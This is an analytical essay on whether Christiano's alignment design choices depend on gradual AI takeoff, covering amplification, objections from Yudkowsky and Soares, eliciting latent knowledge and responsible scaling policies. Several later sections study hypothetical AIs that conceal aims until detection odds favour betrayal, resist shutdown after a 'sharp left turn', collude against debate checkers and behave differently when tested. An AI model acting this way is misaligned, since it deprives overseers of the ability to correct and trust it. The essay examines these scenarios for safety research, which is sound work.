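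Christiano took a similar view in an interview that 80,000 Hours (2018) released in October. He put the chance that an AI developer gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, at perhaps one in four, and guessed that others might say two in three. Since neither side could be confident, he said, everyone needed to be willing to pursue policies that held up in both cases.

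Christiano may still have made design choices that work better in one kind of takeoff, gradual or abrupt, than in the other. A choice depends *explicitly* on gradual progress if he said so, and *implicitly* if he didn't but his reason for it would fail or become much weaker in an abrupt takeoff. It is *independent* if his reason would still hold. Other choices are *motivated by the risk of rapid progress*, which he gave as a reason for them.

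### Working on prosaic AGI

In his November 2016 essay, Christiano recommended working on prosaic AGI partly because researchers could start immediately. They could already write a program that might become extremely capable with enough computing power and adjustment, but nobody could write one that would also pursue its owners' interests. He saw no reason to think that building prosaic AGI would teach anyone how to do that.

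Researchers in 2016 didn't know what kind of neural network a future AI system would use, but Christiano thought this mattered less than it seemed. Even if each kind needed a completely different alignment method, researchers could work on a method for the most likely kind. If that kind had a 25% chance of being the right one, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as productive.

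Neither argument depends on the pace of progress. Christiano did discuss how soon AI might arrive, but AI can arrive early without arriving abruptly. He guessed that an hour of alignment work would be worth ten times as much if AI came within 15 years. If the chance of that is 20%, the early case contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units and the late case 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so about 71% of the value of working now comes from the early case. He also thought early AI was more likely to be prosaic.

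Christiano discussed the pace of progress when he described what might happen if nobody had a method ready. He gave the example of a company with no human managers, run by an AI that had learned to maximise profit. It might undercut its competitors' prices, and also manipulate people and influence government policy. People could instead agree to use only weakened AI systems, but he considered relying on such an agreement especially risky if progress was surprisingly rapid, politics was tense or alignment proved harder than expected.

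An abrupt takeoff could strengthen or weaken the case for this work, depending on its cause. If someone suddenly ran known methods on a huge stock of unused hardware, prosaic AGI would arrive with almost no time to work out how to align it, and people would have to rely on existing research. If the jump came from a new insight into intelligence, the system would not be prosaic, and some or all of the research might not apply.

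Christiano's doubts about missing insights therefore supported this choice as well as his case for gradual takeoff. But the choice didn't require much confidence in prosaic AGI. He put its chance at more than 10%, which he considered enough to make it a priority, and he expected a system based on new ideas to also use many familiar techniques. In the October 2018 interview, he said he would not have minded if earlier researchers had spent years aligning *expert systems*, programs that reason from a large set of rules and facts, and then moved on, because many of the philosophical difficulties would have been the same.

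Christiano was a little more cautious in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from 13 August 2019. He said that if AI didn't work by searching for a policy that performs well in practice, his solution might be totally useless, or it might share some subproblems with the solution people needed.

The risk of rapid progress was one of several motives for this choice. In October 2018 Christiano considered whether safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoff, since a slow one would give other people more chances to do the work later. He guessed that advance work was at most about twice as valuable if takeoff was fast, which would make it well worth doing in either case.

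### Requiring safe AI to be competitive

In February 2017, Christiano wrote that alignment methods should be secure, competitive and scalable. Ideally, a competitive method would produce a safe AI system as efficient and capable as the best anyone could build by any means. He would accept some overhead, provided it grew more slowly than the system, so that the share of resources spent on safety fell towards zero. For example, if the overhead in dollars were the square root of the total cost, a $1 million system would need $1,000 of safety work (0.1%), and a $100 million system would need $10,000 (0.01%).

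One of his reasons concerned research discipline. Researchers can fairly easily see that a method has a serious drawback, such as ruling out a useful technique, but find it very hard to predict how large the drawback will be. If they accept a drawback of unknown size, they can easily persuade themselves that it will be tolerable.

His other reason was that nobody can safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone. Whoever accepted the greatest risk of catastrophe would build the most efficient systems, and a country that held back its AI industry might fall behind a less careful one. Governments could agree on common rules, but the less competitive the safe method is, the harder that becomes.

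Christiano did not mention takeoff in either argument. He made the connection in the October 2018 interview, when Wiblin asked what a gradual takeoff would mean for people trying to make the transition go well. He replied that the first developers of human-level AI would probably be working in a world that already contained a lot of AI almost as good. They would have little breathing room and could not be picky about what they used their system for. They would need safe AI that could compete with everybody else's systems at whatever tasks people wanted AI to do. He said this made the technical problem substantially harder.

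How much capability a developer can give up for safety and still stay ahead depends on the size of its lead. Suppose that making a system safe halves its capability. A developer 40% ahead of its closest rival would drop to 70% of the rival's level, but one with systems 64 times as capable would still have systems 32 times as capable. As described in the first section, a six-month lead puts a developer 40% ahead if capability doubles every year, and makes its systems 64 times as capable if capability doubles every month.

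Christiano recognised that a developer can have a large lead without any jump in progress. The speed of progress was his main reason for sympathy with the fast-takeoff view. If AI systems advanced every three months by the equivalent of doubling the size of an animal's brain, a developer could keep its work secret for nine months and end up with the equivalent of a brain eight times as large. It could then be selective about how to use that system. Competitiveness therefore matters most when takeoff is gradual and slow enough for rivals to stay close.

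The extra time needed for safe training would still matter in an abrupt takeoff, but mostly beforehand. If the leading project is six months from a decisive system, its rival is twelve months away, and safe training takes nine months longer, both projects will know that the rival will get there first if the leader trains safely and the rival doesn't.

Researchers at MIRI apparently put less weight on competitiveness. An AI Impacts interviewer had heard people there describe their aim as an AI that could work out how to copy a strawberry without messing anything else up too badly. Christiano thought a solution to his problem should make this possible, but he found it a little odd to define competitiveness for such a task. AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* says MIRI has the less ambitious goal of building a narrow aligned AI without destroying the world.

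In October 2018, Christiano described the related idea that an AI might need to take only one *pivotal act*, an action that greatly improves humanity's position on alignment. An AI used once for a single purpose doesn't have to be cheap or good at other tasks, but it must change the situation for everybody, which is much easier for a system far ahead of all others. If dozens of companies have systems that are nearly as good, an AI with one narrow skill may not change much.

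MIRI's preference may therefore have come partly from expecting an abrupt takeoff, but Christiano gave a different explanation. He guessed that people at MIRI were more willing to settle for an AI that does one thing because they were more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem at all. These accounts of MIRI's position come from Christiano and his interviewers, and MIRI's own researchers might have described it differently.

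Christiano guessed that if 10% of powerful AI systems were aligned, the future would be about 10% as good as if all of them were. He also had no strong preference between getting a tenth of the future for certain and having a one-in-ten chance of getting all of it. By that reasoning, a more competitive method could help in either kind of takeoff, by increasing people's share of influence if it was gradual or their chance of winning if it was abrupt.

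This is the only one of the seven choices that Christiano explicitly tied to gradual takeoff, and it depends on gradual takeoff only partly. He made the connection about twenty months after publishing the requirement, so it may not have been part of his original motive. The argument about research discipline would hold however takeoff went.

### Requiring methods to scale

A *scalable* method keeps working just as well when the underlying learning systems become much more powerful. This requirement rules out many methods, such as writing a reward function by hand. The function will capture only roughly what people want, and a sufficiently capable AI will find the places where it is wrong.

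Christiano gave three reasons for this requirement in February 2017. As with competitiveness, he thought researchers would be too optimistic about how long an imperfect method would last. He also pointed out that somebody has to keep repairing a method that keeps breaking. Finally, if AI progressed rapidly, especially because AI systems were doing much of the research, developers might have to keep their systems aligned while the systems' abilities were changing quickly.

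Suppose each doubling of capability breaks the current method, and researchers need six months to repair it. They have plenty of time if capability doubles every two years, but if it doubles every three months, each year brings two years' worth of repairs. A scalable method would not need these repairs.

He gave a similar reason for requiring methods to be *secure*, meaning that an AI should never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people. Engineers are used to technology that changes slowly compared with human planning, so they can build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. He thought powerful AI would quite likely arrive during or after a period of acceleration, which would undermine that approach.

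Christiano asked for scalable methods a year before he wrote his takeoff essay. In October 2018, he thought AI might plausibly take about two years to go from having very significant economic effects to doing literally everything. He wanted scalable methods both to prepare for the kind of takeoff he expected and to protect against being wrong about it.

Scalability would matter even more in an abrupt takeoff, because researchers could not test their methods on a series of increasingly capable systems. A method they had tried only on weak systems would have to work on a very strong one. Christiano cited the risk of rapid progress as a motivation when he chose to seek scalable methods.

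Critics have asked whether the requirement is worth the effort. Some said that an AI capable of a pivotal act need not be radically smarter than people, so developers could manage without a method that works at every level of ability. Another reader of the 2017 post worried that scalable and secure methods might be impossible, but that no one would be able to show this. Researchers could then spend years looking for them when simpler methods would have been good enough in practice.

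Christiano answered that researchers would at least learn where the obstacle was, which would help them weaken the requirements sensibly and help governments prepare. That answer is reasonable if researchers can identify the obstacle. It doesn't help in the case the reader described, where researchers find neither a method nor a proof that none exists.

Christiano became somewhat more flexible about whether a method had to scale perfectly. In August 2019 he told AI Impacts that the lack of a perfectly scalable method would not necessarily be very bad news, because one that worked almost all the time might be enough. He gave at least a one in three chance that researchers would solve the whole problem on paper in advance. In October 2018 he had also said that as powerful AI came closer, it would make more sense to look at particular problems people wanted to solve and extend the methods to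 cover them. But this fallback depends on gradual progress, because researchers need to see the problems early enough to work on them.

### Limiting the goal to intent alignment

Christiano used to call intent alignment "AI alignment". He adopted the narrower name after a long argument about terminology, because people at MIRI used "aligned AI" to mean an AI that produces good outcomes when someone runs it. He strongly objected to that definition.

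Christiano wanted to divide a large problem into pieces that different people could work on. If an AI is helping to build a nuclear reactor, he told AI Impacts, AI researchers should worry about whether it might go wrong, but people who understand nuclear waste are better placed to deal with the danger from the waste. In the same interview, he estimated that failures of alignment would make the future about 10% worse in expectation. The estimate covered only cases in which people tried to build an AI that did what they wanted and got one that wasn't trying to. He warned that he had more or less made up the number.

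This choice did not depend on gradual progress. Christiano did not mention the pace of progress when he explained it, and his reason holds for any kind of takeoff, since a clearly defined problem is easier to work on and an AI that is trying to harm its operator is dangerous however fast AI improves.

It is less clear whether solving the narrow problem would be enough. Suppose a well-meaning AI misjudges the pressures in a chemical plant and the plant explodes. In a gradual takeoff, people investigate, and other plants may use designs from other AIs that didn't make the same mistake. In an abrupt takeoff, a single AI might be designing most of the world's chemical plants, power grids and medicines, so one mistake could do far more damage. But a much more capable AI would probably make fewer such mistakes.

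### Leaving later problems to later people and AI systems

In August 2019 Christiano said that if a developer builds an aligned AI, and that AI later builds a second one that wants to destroy everything, the first AI is at fault. He said that preventing this was not his job, but he thought people at MIRI would say it was their job.

Christiano took responsibility for only a limited period. Whoever has to align the second AI will be much smarter than today's researchers and will know more about the circumstances, so work done now is less likely to determine whether they succeed. He hoped to leave these successors, mostly AIs, in a situation about as good as ours. They might not solve the problem in the same way, and could instead agree not to build anything more dangerous, as people might.

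Christiano brought up the old argument that alignment is hard because an AI might redesign itself repeatedly. He thought developers would make only a few large changes to their systems before the systems were intelligent enough that the developers' own work should be obsolete, so they would have no reason to plan for dozens of generations. He didn't mention takeoff here, and his reasoning works at least as well if progress comes in big steps.

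He needed the first step to be small, though, as his analogy to animal breeding in the same interview shows. He said it might not be very hard to breed an animal that was modestly smarter than humans, docile and friendly. As he understood MIRI's reply, nobody could breed an animal that would stay friendly after radical changes in its intelligence or situation. He didn't see why that was necessary, since he only wanted to create something "slightly superhuman" that would work with him to breed a friendly animal slightly smarter than itself.

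MIRI's condition is reasonable if the first animal is vastly smarter than its breeder. The animal would have to be friendly at a level of intelligence that nobody had observed, with no slightly superhuman assistant to help check whether it was. The breeder also could not leave the problem to somebody better placed, because he would already be facing it.

This choice therefore implicitly depends on small steps, at least at first. It depends much less on gradual progress in the world, because a secret project could pass the problem from one system to the next many times within a few months.

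Christiano admitted that he and MIRI had made little progress on this disagreement. He thought MIRI's researchers might have an intuition that control gradually breaks down over successive generations, whereas he found it plausible that smarter and smarter successors would keep everything under control.

### Relying on human course correction

As of August 2019, Christiano's case for course correction was that people who stay in control can work out their long-term aims later. He told Wiblin and Harris that the AI mostly needs a good enough understanding of what people mean by staying in control and staying informed. He did not mention the pace of progress in this explanation.

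The design choice depends less on gradual progress if the AI that people have to correct already wants to leave them in control. In that case, people need not lose control in an abrupt takeoff. Even if the AI is far more capable than anyone expected, it can explain its plans, wait for an answer and avoid doing anything irreversible in the meantime.

Some of Christiano's critics, including people at MIRI, doubted that people could keep up even then. They pictured a slow, poorly informed person trying to adjust the training of ever more sophisticated machines and probably just adding noise. In October 2018 Christiano answered that people would make the adjustments themselves only in the early stages. He expected the AI systems of the time to do most of the adjusting later, and to help faster as they got faster themselves.

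Christiano imagined that people might stop giving AI systems any input in, say, 2042, because by then they had one they trusted to judge well enough by human standards. The difficulty he saw was that this system would never have learned from anything that happened in 2043, so it would have to be reliable enough to help train its own successor.

People who discover that they have built an AI that resists correction need a second chance, and Christiano said in October 2018 that gradual takeoff is much more likely to give them one. He compared gradual takeoff to pressing a new button every day, rather than pressing a single button that either destroys the world or doesn't. People are very unhappy on the days when something goes wrong, but the world doesn't end until perhaps the sixtieth button. He had also written in the takeoff essay that a slow takeoff would give people some time to experiment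 with different approaches to safety, though only a few years.

In August 2019, Christiano told AI Impacts that he hoped to learn from experience with weaker AI systems. For example, developers might catch an AI being nice only so that it could betray them later, despite modest efforts to prevent this. That would be bad news, but very useful to discover while the system was too weak to succeed.

These remarks nearly make the dependence explicit. But Christiano was describing how a gradual takeoff helps safety work in general, and he didn't say that his reliance on course correction depended on it. He was also wary of trial and error as the main plan. His 2017 requirements were an attempt to find methods that didn't need it, and in 2019 he thought that relying on a lot of it sounded pretty bad. His reliance on course correction depends implicitly on gradual progress, because people might have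 no chance to correct a serious failure in an abrupt takeoff.

### Keeping the steps in training small

Christiano first recommended small steps in 2014. He was more specific in October 2018, when he compared iterated amplification to a team of 20 people overseeing one person slightly smarter than any of them. By "slightly" he meant one gradient step, a single small update to the network during training. The model starts out identical to the copies that help oversee it, and the update makes it very slightly better. The copies are then updated too, and the process repeats.

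He did not mention the pace of AI progress on either occasion. Steps this small can also add up to a great deal of progress in a short time. If a model becomes 1,000 times as capable over a training run of a million updates, and the gain is spread evenly, each update adds about 0.0007%. If the entire gain comes in 1,000 of the updates, each of those adds about 0.7%, so a team of 20 copies is still overseeing a model less than 1% more capable than any one of them.

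If the whole run takes ten days, those 1,000 updates take about 14 minutes. A thousandfold gain in that time would look like a very abrupt takeoff to the rest of the world. People could not judge new examples at that speed, so the process would depend on AI systems that had already learned to judge for them.

Amplification runs alongside ordinary training and adds no extra stages, so competition is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The extra work comes from consulting the overseers, which affects how competitive the method is.

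So the choice does not depend on gradual progress in the world, though it does depend on a small update making only a small difference to what the model can do, which Christiano took for granted in his description.

### The seven verdicts

Christiano gave his reasons at different times between 2014 and 2019, so the table includes their dates.

| Choice | Reason and date | Did he mention the pace of progress? | What happens to the reason in an abrupt takeoff | Verdict |
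|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working on prosaic AGI | Work can start now, and nobody has a method ready (November 2016) | Yes, as one of several dangers | Stronger if known methods cause the jump, weaker if a new insight does | Motivated partly by the risk of rapid progress |
| Requiring competitiveness | Costs are hard to predict, and careful developers may fall behind (February 2017) | Not in 2017, but he linked it to gradual takeoff in October 2018 | Weaker for a project with a large lead, though it still matters in the race beforehand | Explicitly dependent, in part |
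| Requiring scalability | Imperfect methods need constant repair, and AI may change quickly (February 2017) | Yes | Stronger | Motivated by the risk of rapid progress |
| Limiting the goal to intent alignment | It separates out a problem that researchers can work on (August 2019) | No | Unchanged, but honest mistakes may do more damage | Independent |
| Leaving later problems to later people and AI systems | They will be smarter and better informed (August 2019) | No | Fails if the first superhuman system is far beyond its makers | Implicitly dependent, mainly on small steps in training |
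| Relying on human course correction | People can work out their long-term aims later if they stay in control (August 2019) | Not when he gave the reason, but he said in October 2018 that gradual takeoff allows time to learn | Holds if the AI cooperates, but people may get no second chance if it doesn't | Implicitly dependent |
| Keeping steps in training small | Small changes are easier to predict, and existing systems can help oversee the next (December 2014 and October 2018) | No | Unchanged if capability still rises smoothly from one update to the next | Independent of gradual progress in the world |

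## What happens to these schemes if capability jumps?

Small steps in training protect the overseer only if developers can take them. The damage a capability jump does to a scheme depends on where it happens.

A *jump between models*, a large difference between one system a developer builds and the next, may reveal little about the technology. In the exchange published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano expected AI coding assistants to become more useful smoothly, with the size of each step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release. A company that releases nothing for two years will seem to have made a leap with its next release, but it may have all the intermediate versions internally.

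A *jump during training* is a steep rise in a model's ability over a short part of one training run. Versions of intermediate ability may have existed for only a few minutes, or not at all.

A model's behaviour can change abruptly without a jump in its ability. Once it can foresee what people will do if they catch it misbehaving, it may behave well at one level of ability and very differently at a slightly higher one.

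### Dividing a tenfold jump

Suppose help from the current model lets an overseer judge systems up to three times as capable as that model. The developer wants a system ten times as capable. If r is the overseer's reach and J is the total increase, the developer needs n steps, where n is the smallest whole number for which

r^n ≥ J

If each model can be at most three times as capable as the last, a tenfold increase takes three steps, because two reach only ninefold. With three equal steps, each model is about 2.15 times as capable as the last, and capability goes from 1 to 2.15, 4.64 and then 10. Under the same threefold limit, a hundredfold increase takes five steps and a thousandfold increase takes seven.

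This works only if the developer can train the two models in the middle and each is trustworthy enough to help judge the next. Suppose that as the developer adds computing power, ability goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2 and then straight to 8, whatever the developer tries. With help from the model at 2, the overseer can judge systems only up to 6. The developer can stop at 2, find a way to extend the overseer's reach, or train the model at 8 without adequate supervision. This single fourfold gap is a bigger problem for the scheme than a thousandfold rise spread over many models would be.

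If the steep part of a training run lasts for a few hundred updates, the developer can save copies of the model during the rise and use them as the missing helpers. Ten equal percentage steps would divide a tenfold rise into increases of about 26% each. But someone has to notice the rise and repeat that part of the run with better oversight. Otherwise, the model at level 10 will have learned from an overseer who could judge systems only up to level 3.

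The developer also has to know the overseer's reach. If everyone believes it is 3 but it is really 2, the first step to 2.15 is already slightly too large, and the developer might not be able to tell from the overseer's scores. A cautious developer could assume a reach of 1.5, but a tenfold increase would then take six steps instead of three.

### Is the first step already too large?

Yudkowsky says little about the pace of AI progress in his 2018 assessment, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. But one of his main objections implies that amplification would have to begin with a jump in capability.

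Exact imitation interested Yudkowsky more than any other part of Christiano's approach. Suppose somebody asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A test can show that the program solves cubes, but it is much harder to rule out side effects, such as the program using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An AI that learns only from test results might write a program with such side effects, but a perfect imitation of an honest programmer would not, because it would have only the programmer's own properties.

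Imitating someone exactly takes more ability than doing the same task well. Building a Go program that a scholar can't distinguish from the historical master Shusaku is harder than building one that beats him. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, but they need pencil and paper to imitate one. Yudkowsky argued that an AI would already be very powerful if it could imitate even a person with an IQ of 90 for one day, faithfully enough to stay decent inside a vast bureaucracy of copies. Developers would have to make that AI safe before they could start amplifying it.

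Developers could settle for a rougher imitation of a human, but they would lose some of the protection. Yudkowsky was happy with an imitation that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, but not with one that people merely couldn't tell from a human, because it might have any fault that people can't detect. He expected that an attempt at the scheme would never get started, would fail because the imitators were too weak, or would kill everyone because they were too strong.

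Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he had not planned to rely on it. His imitators would "mess up all over the place", but he hoped to keep them aligned even if they were much less intelligent than a person. To find hidden faults, he wanted informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer gets some insight into the weaker agent's thinking. For example, the agent could share part of its network with a second model that generates explanations. He also wanted ways to find the situations in which an agent was most likely to do something terrible, or to prove that it wouldn't. He considered both problems hard, and said that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

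In a 2017 online exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano explained why he thought the first step could be small. He argued that before people try to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. He thought gradient descent would almost necessarily make intelligence rise continuously, so the gap between the smartest aligned system and the one in training would always be small. Alignment would be an *inductive invariant*, meaning that if one model is aligned, the training process makes the next one aligned too. The first model would be less intelligent than people and similar in kind to AI that already existed. He invited anyone who thought this impossible to say so while the claim was easy to test.

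Another participant, trying to answer for Yudkowsky, argued that even a fairly stupid aligned AI might need a learning process powerful enough to produce dangerous optimisers inside the model. The participant also argued that someone who didn't care about safety would skip the long sequence of imitations and build the IQ 200 system directly.

Christiano has had the better of the argument about where to start, because language models learned to imitate a great deal of human writing without first becoming superintelligent. In June 2022, he wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that progress in language modelling had raised to roughly 50% his estimate of the probability that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI transformed the world. None of this shows that an imitation keeps the good intentions of the person it imitates.

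Yudkowsky's other main objection was that amplification itself might produce an ability that nobody in the team could supervise. When he asked what a large team of agents would look like before distillation, Christiano described people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

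For a concrete test, he imagined agents who start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of it. He asked how a team of them would come to use *Hessian-free optimisation*, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no obvious everyday metaphor. They might manage it by blindly operating something like a computer. But then their good intentions could not affect what the computer did, since none of them could tell whether it was using the method for good or evil.

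Christiano answered that particular optimisation pressures make a system unaligned, not magic. He therefore wanted to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He conceded that aligned agents can still carry out unaligned optimisation together, in which case "we're back to square one". He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which they would predict different results.

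Christiano considered all of the difficulties in Yudkowsky's assessment legitimate and largely agreed with how Yudkowsky described them. But he thought other approaches to alignment faced most of the same problems, and that working on more abstract questions first postponed dealing with them.

### When good behaviour stops paying

In 2021, Yudkowsky gave an example of a jump in behaviour. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it does from its programmers will come before one that can hide everything, though perhaps by only two hours. The earlier AI won't try anything, because it doesn't want to get caught.

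A simple calculation shows how smooth progress in ability can produce this. Suppose an AI has aims its developers would object to. It gains G if it acts on them successfully and loses L if somebody catches it. If p is its chance of staying hidden, acting is worthwhile when

p·G > (1 − p)·L, which means p > L/(G + L)

If getting caught is 19 times as bad for the AI as success is good, it will attempt a betrayal only when its chance of staying hidden is above 95%. Models with a 90%, 92% or 94% chance all behave perfectly, but the next one, at 96%, does attempt it. A plot of attempted betrayals against ability would therefore stay at zero until the catastrophe happened.

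Yudkowsky also thought people would misread the early signs. A weaker AI might understand just enough to avoid some behavior its operators would object to, and he expected the operators to be pleased. If they were alarmed instead, he doubted they could fix the problem before somebody else went ahead.

Making the steps smaller doesn't remove this danger, since the models at 94% and 96% have almost the same abilities. Amplification would have to prevent the bad aims from forming. If the model at 94% already has them, its copies are on the team that judges the model at 96%, and they may have no reason to report what they see. In that case, the failure happened several models before the jump in behaviour.

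Testing can catch some of these models, but rare betrayals are expensive to find. In 2018, Yudkowsky considered a scheme, as he remembered it from Christiano, in which a million different AIs predict what a person will say and developers discard any whose predictions turn out to be unfaithful. Suppose a dishonest predictor moves just one millionth of its probability to messages it wants to slip in. Each comparison with a real person then lowers its odds, relative to an honest predictor, by a factor of 0.999999. After a million comparisons the odds have fallen only to

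0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about seven million comparisons, each requiring a day of thought from a person. Yudkowsky raised his estimate to 14 million after allowing for some dishonest predictors that get lucky.

Christiano guessed that, under plausible assumptions, better mathematics could reduce this to a small fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about using a large collection of predictors, and now had more hope for verification and for methods that let people see how a model works. He agreed that a safe system a million times slower than an unsafe one would be useless, and thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost hopeless.

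Christiano doesn't seem to have answered the point about 95% concealment in the 2021 exchange. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he addressed a related idea, that AIs will hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to cause trouble. He argued that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which selects strongly against any system that holds back. So before an AI can build molecular machines, people will have seen AIs do things only slightly less impressive.

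This answer works well for hidden abilities but less well for hidden intentions. An AI could do its best work and pass every test while waiting for a chance to seize control. Christiano largely granted this in the same list. He wrote that at some level of ability, AIs with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training, because doing so helps them keep their influence. He also thought there was a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup that people had little opportunity to resist.

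Christiano accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first try that really matters, but thought they could do many useful experiments before then. For example, researchers can study how a model might change its behaviour to look aligned while the models that do this are still too weak to succeed.

The same argument affects debate. Yudkowsky expected that AIs capable of changing the world would also be able to manipulate people, and that they might cooperate against the humans checking them, which would make debate between them pointless. Christiano replied that debate doesn't depend on what the AIs want, because training can search for a system that raises convincing objections to another system's proposals. He also expected AIs to be at least as good at research as at persuasion, since developers will mainly train them for research. His reply works best if training has already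 produced an AI that objects whenever it should, but an AI that objects only when the judge could have found the fault herself would be hard to tell from an honest one.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, predicted that an AI's abilities would jump at some point as it began to generalise much better, applying what it had learned to subjects far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He called this a "sharp left turn" and expected that the AI's alignment would not generalise along with its abilities.

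His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which usually helped them do so. Their descendants became intelligent enough to understand what evolution had selected them for, but they didn't adopt it as their goal. They invented contraception, which showed that behaviour that had looked like the pursuit of reproduction was a set of shallower habits.

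Soares thought the same would happen to AI because every capable system learns roughly the same lessons from the world about how to reason accurately, while no equally strong pressure pushes it towards a particular goal. He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games to follow instructions, accept being shut down and give good answers to moral questions. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities begin to generalise, and it realises that being shut down would interfere with almost anything it might want, so it no longer accepts shutdown, though it keeps what it learned about accurate reasoning.

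He added that this didn't require an AI to improve its own design, since humans far surpassed the other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains. He also acknowledged that good behaviour before the turn is hardly evidence against his view. A better understanding of how intelligence works could change his mind, and he could imagine thresholds of ability that would affect his view if AIs passed them without a turn. But the most convincing evidence, a full superintelligence that had never gone through one, would come too late.

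Christiano's closest answer to Soares is again in his June 2022 list, which was a reply to Yudkowsky. He said existing ways of training AI don't need alignment to survive a drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. If OpenMind trained its AI to accept shutdown but stopped while the AI was still weak, he would presumably expect trouble too. He also still preferred to compare training to animal breeding rather than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought that if people bred humans for friendliness, and the smartest of the friendly ones carefully continued the breeding, the process might plausibly not break down until abilities were far beyond those of humans today.

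He also came quite close to Soares in conceding that an AI learns a good model of the world more robustly than it learns a habit like "generally being nice". Even an AI that copies examples of niceness is likely to end up predicting whatever process produced the examples. He thought people mostly didn't yet know how AI systems would generalise, and that Yudkowsky was far too confident about it.

The disagreement is largely about whether developers can keep retraining the AI while it is changing. One researcher who takes the sharp left turn seriously accepted that the turn would not be a problem if every AI thought like its supervisors, had similar powers, and was realigned at every step, but called that assumption dubious.

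In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) gave a reason why small training updates might fail as a safeguard. He pointed out that much of humanity's ability comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. An AI might similarly gain many of its abilities by thinking, taking notes or building tools, without any training update. Gradient descent could not then correct its aims a little each time its abilities grew a little. Christiano's remark that gradient descent makes intelligence rise almost continuously doesn't cover this case. Developers could still measure the AI often and restrict what it stores between tasks, but that would be a different safeguard.

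### Asking the model what it knows

At ARC, Christiano looked for a method that would depend less on gradual improvement. In ARC's December 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how to train a model to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer themselves.

The report's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the recording looks fine, but the AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone. People want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the system that answers questions about what the AI knows, including whether the diamond is still there.

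Developers can train the reporter on cases where they know the right answer, but two different kinds of reporter would answer those cases correctly. One translates what the AI knows into human terms, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers match until somebody fools the camera, which is when people need the first kind.

In a footnote to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano listed ten of the difficulties that the report discusses, and several apply to his earlier schemes. Gradient descent may find an understanding of the world more efficiently than human science can, even if AI does the science. An AI could then know things that a team of people and weaker models would not discover. He also wrote that most known training methods, including those in practical use, seem limited to questions that people could answer with much more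 computation, which isn't always enough. Iterated amplification appears to have this limit because it aims at what a person could work out with a huge number of copies of themselves.

ARC studied the problem by assuming the worst. One researcher proposes a training method, and another describes a way it could fail. A single plausible story of failure is enough to reject the method, however unlikely the story is. This approach doesn't require predicting how fast AI will improve. A reporter that really translated what the AI knew would also be useful after a large jump in capability, because an overseer much less capable than the AI could still ask whether the diamond was there.

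This reduces the dependence on small steps but may not remove it. Soares imagined developers training the reporter alongside the AI. If the AI suddenly invents new concepts, the reporter may be unable to interpret them. If the reporter becomes powerful enough to keep up, developers have to worry about whether it is still honest. Soares admitted that he was responding to an imagined version of the plan and might have misunderstood it. But a worst-case method would have to handle this case, and ARC had not solved the general problem.

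Christiano also continued to prefer training in which the overseer improves with the model. In 2022 he agreed with Yudkowsky that there is probably no fixed, physically implemented reward that people would want an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximise. He was most optimistic about rewards that "get smarter in parallel with the agent". Although his research at ARC involved no forecast about the world, the training he favoured still needed the agent to improve in small enough steps for the reward to keep up.

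Christiano described his research as focused on cases in which almost everything goes against people. He did not mean this as a forecast, and he thought much of humanity's chance of survival lay in easier worlds.

### Testing at intervals

Christiano's support for *responsible scaling policies* makes more sense as preparation for those easier worlds. Under such a policy, an AI developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises in advance what protections it will have before it goes further. ARC's evaluations team, which later became METR, promoted the idea. In October 2023, Christiano wrote that it was defensible for developers to continue if they had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to increasing risk. He thought a united world could reduce the risk further with a long, enforced global pause, but he did not expect one without much clearer evidence of danger.

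A plan to detect increasing risk works only if the risk increases slowly enough to detect. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, for example, called for tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The warning level was supposed to leave a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase. If a model barely passes one test, a fourfold increase before the next test still leaves a margin of 1.5 times.

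This arithmetic is sound if dangerous abilities grow roughly in line with effective compute, but it fails if doubling effective compute takes a model from useless to very useful for a weapons designer. The policy therefore assumes gradual progress in a fairly narrow sense. It requires that no dangerous ability cross the whole margin between two tests, whether or not the world economy takes four years to double.

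How much a model improves between tests also depends on how far apart the tests are. If its abilities double every four months, as recent estimates suggest for the length of task an AI can complete, they increase by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. When progress speeds up, tests at fixed intervals allow larger jumps. However often developers test, they won't catch the AI in Yudkowsky's example if it knows when they are testing it.

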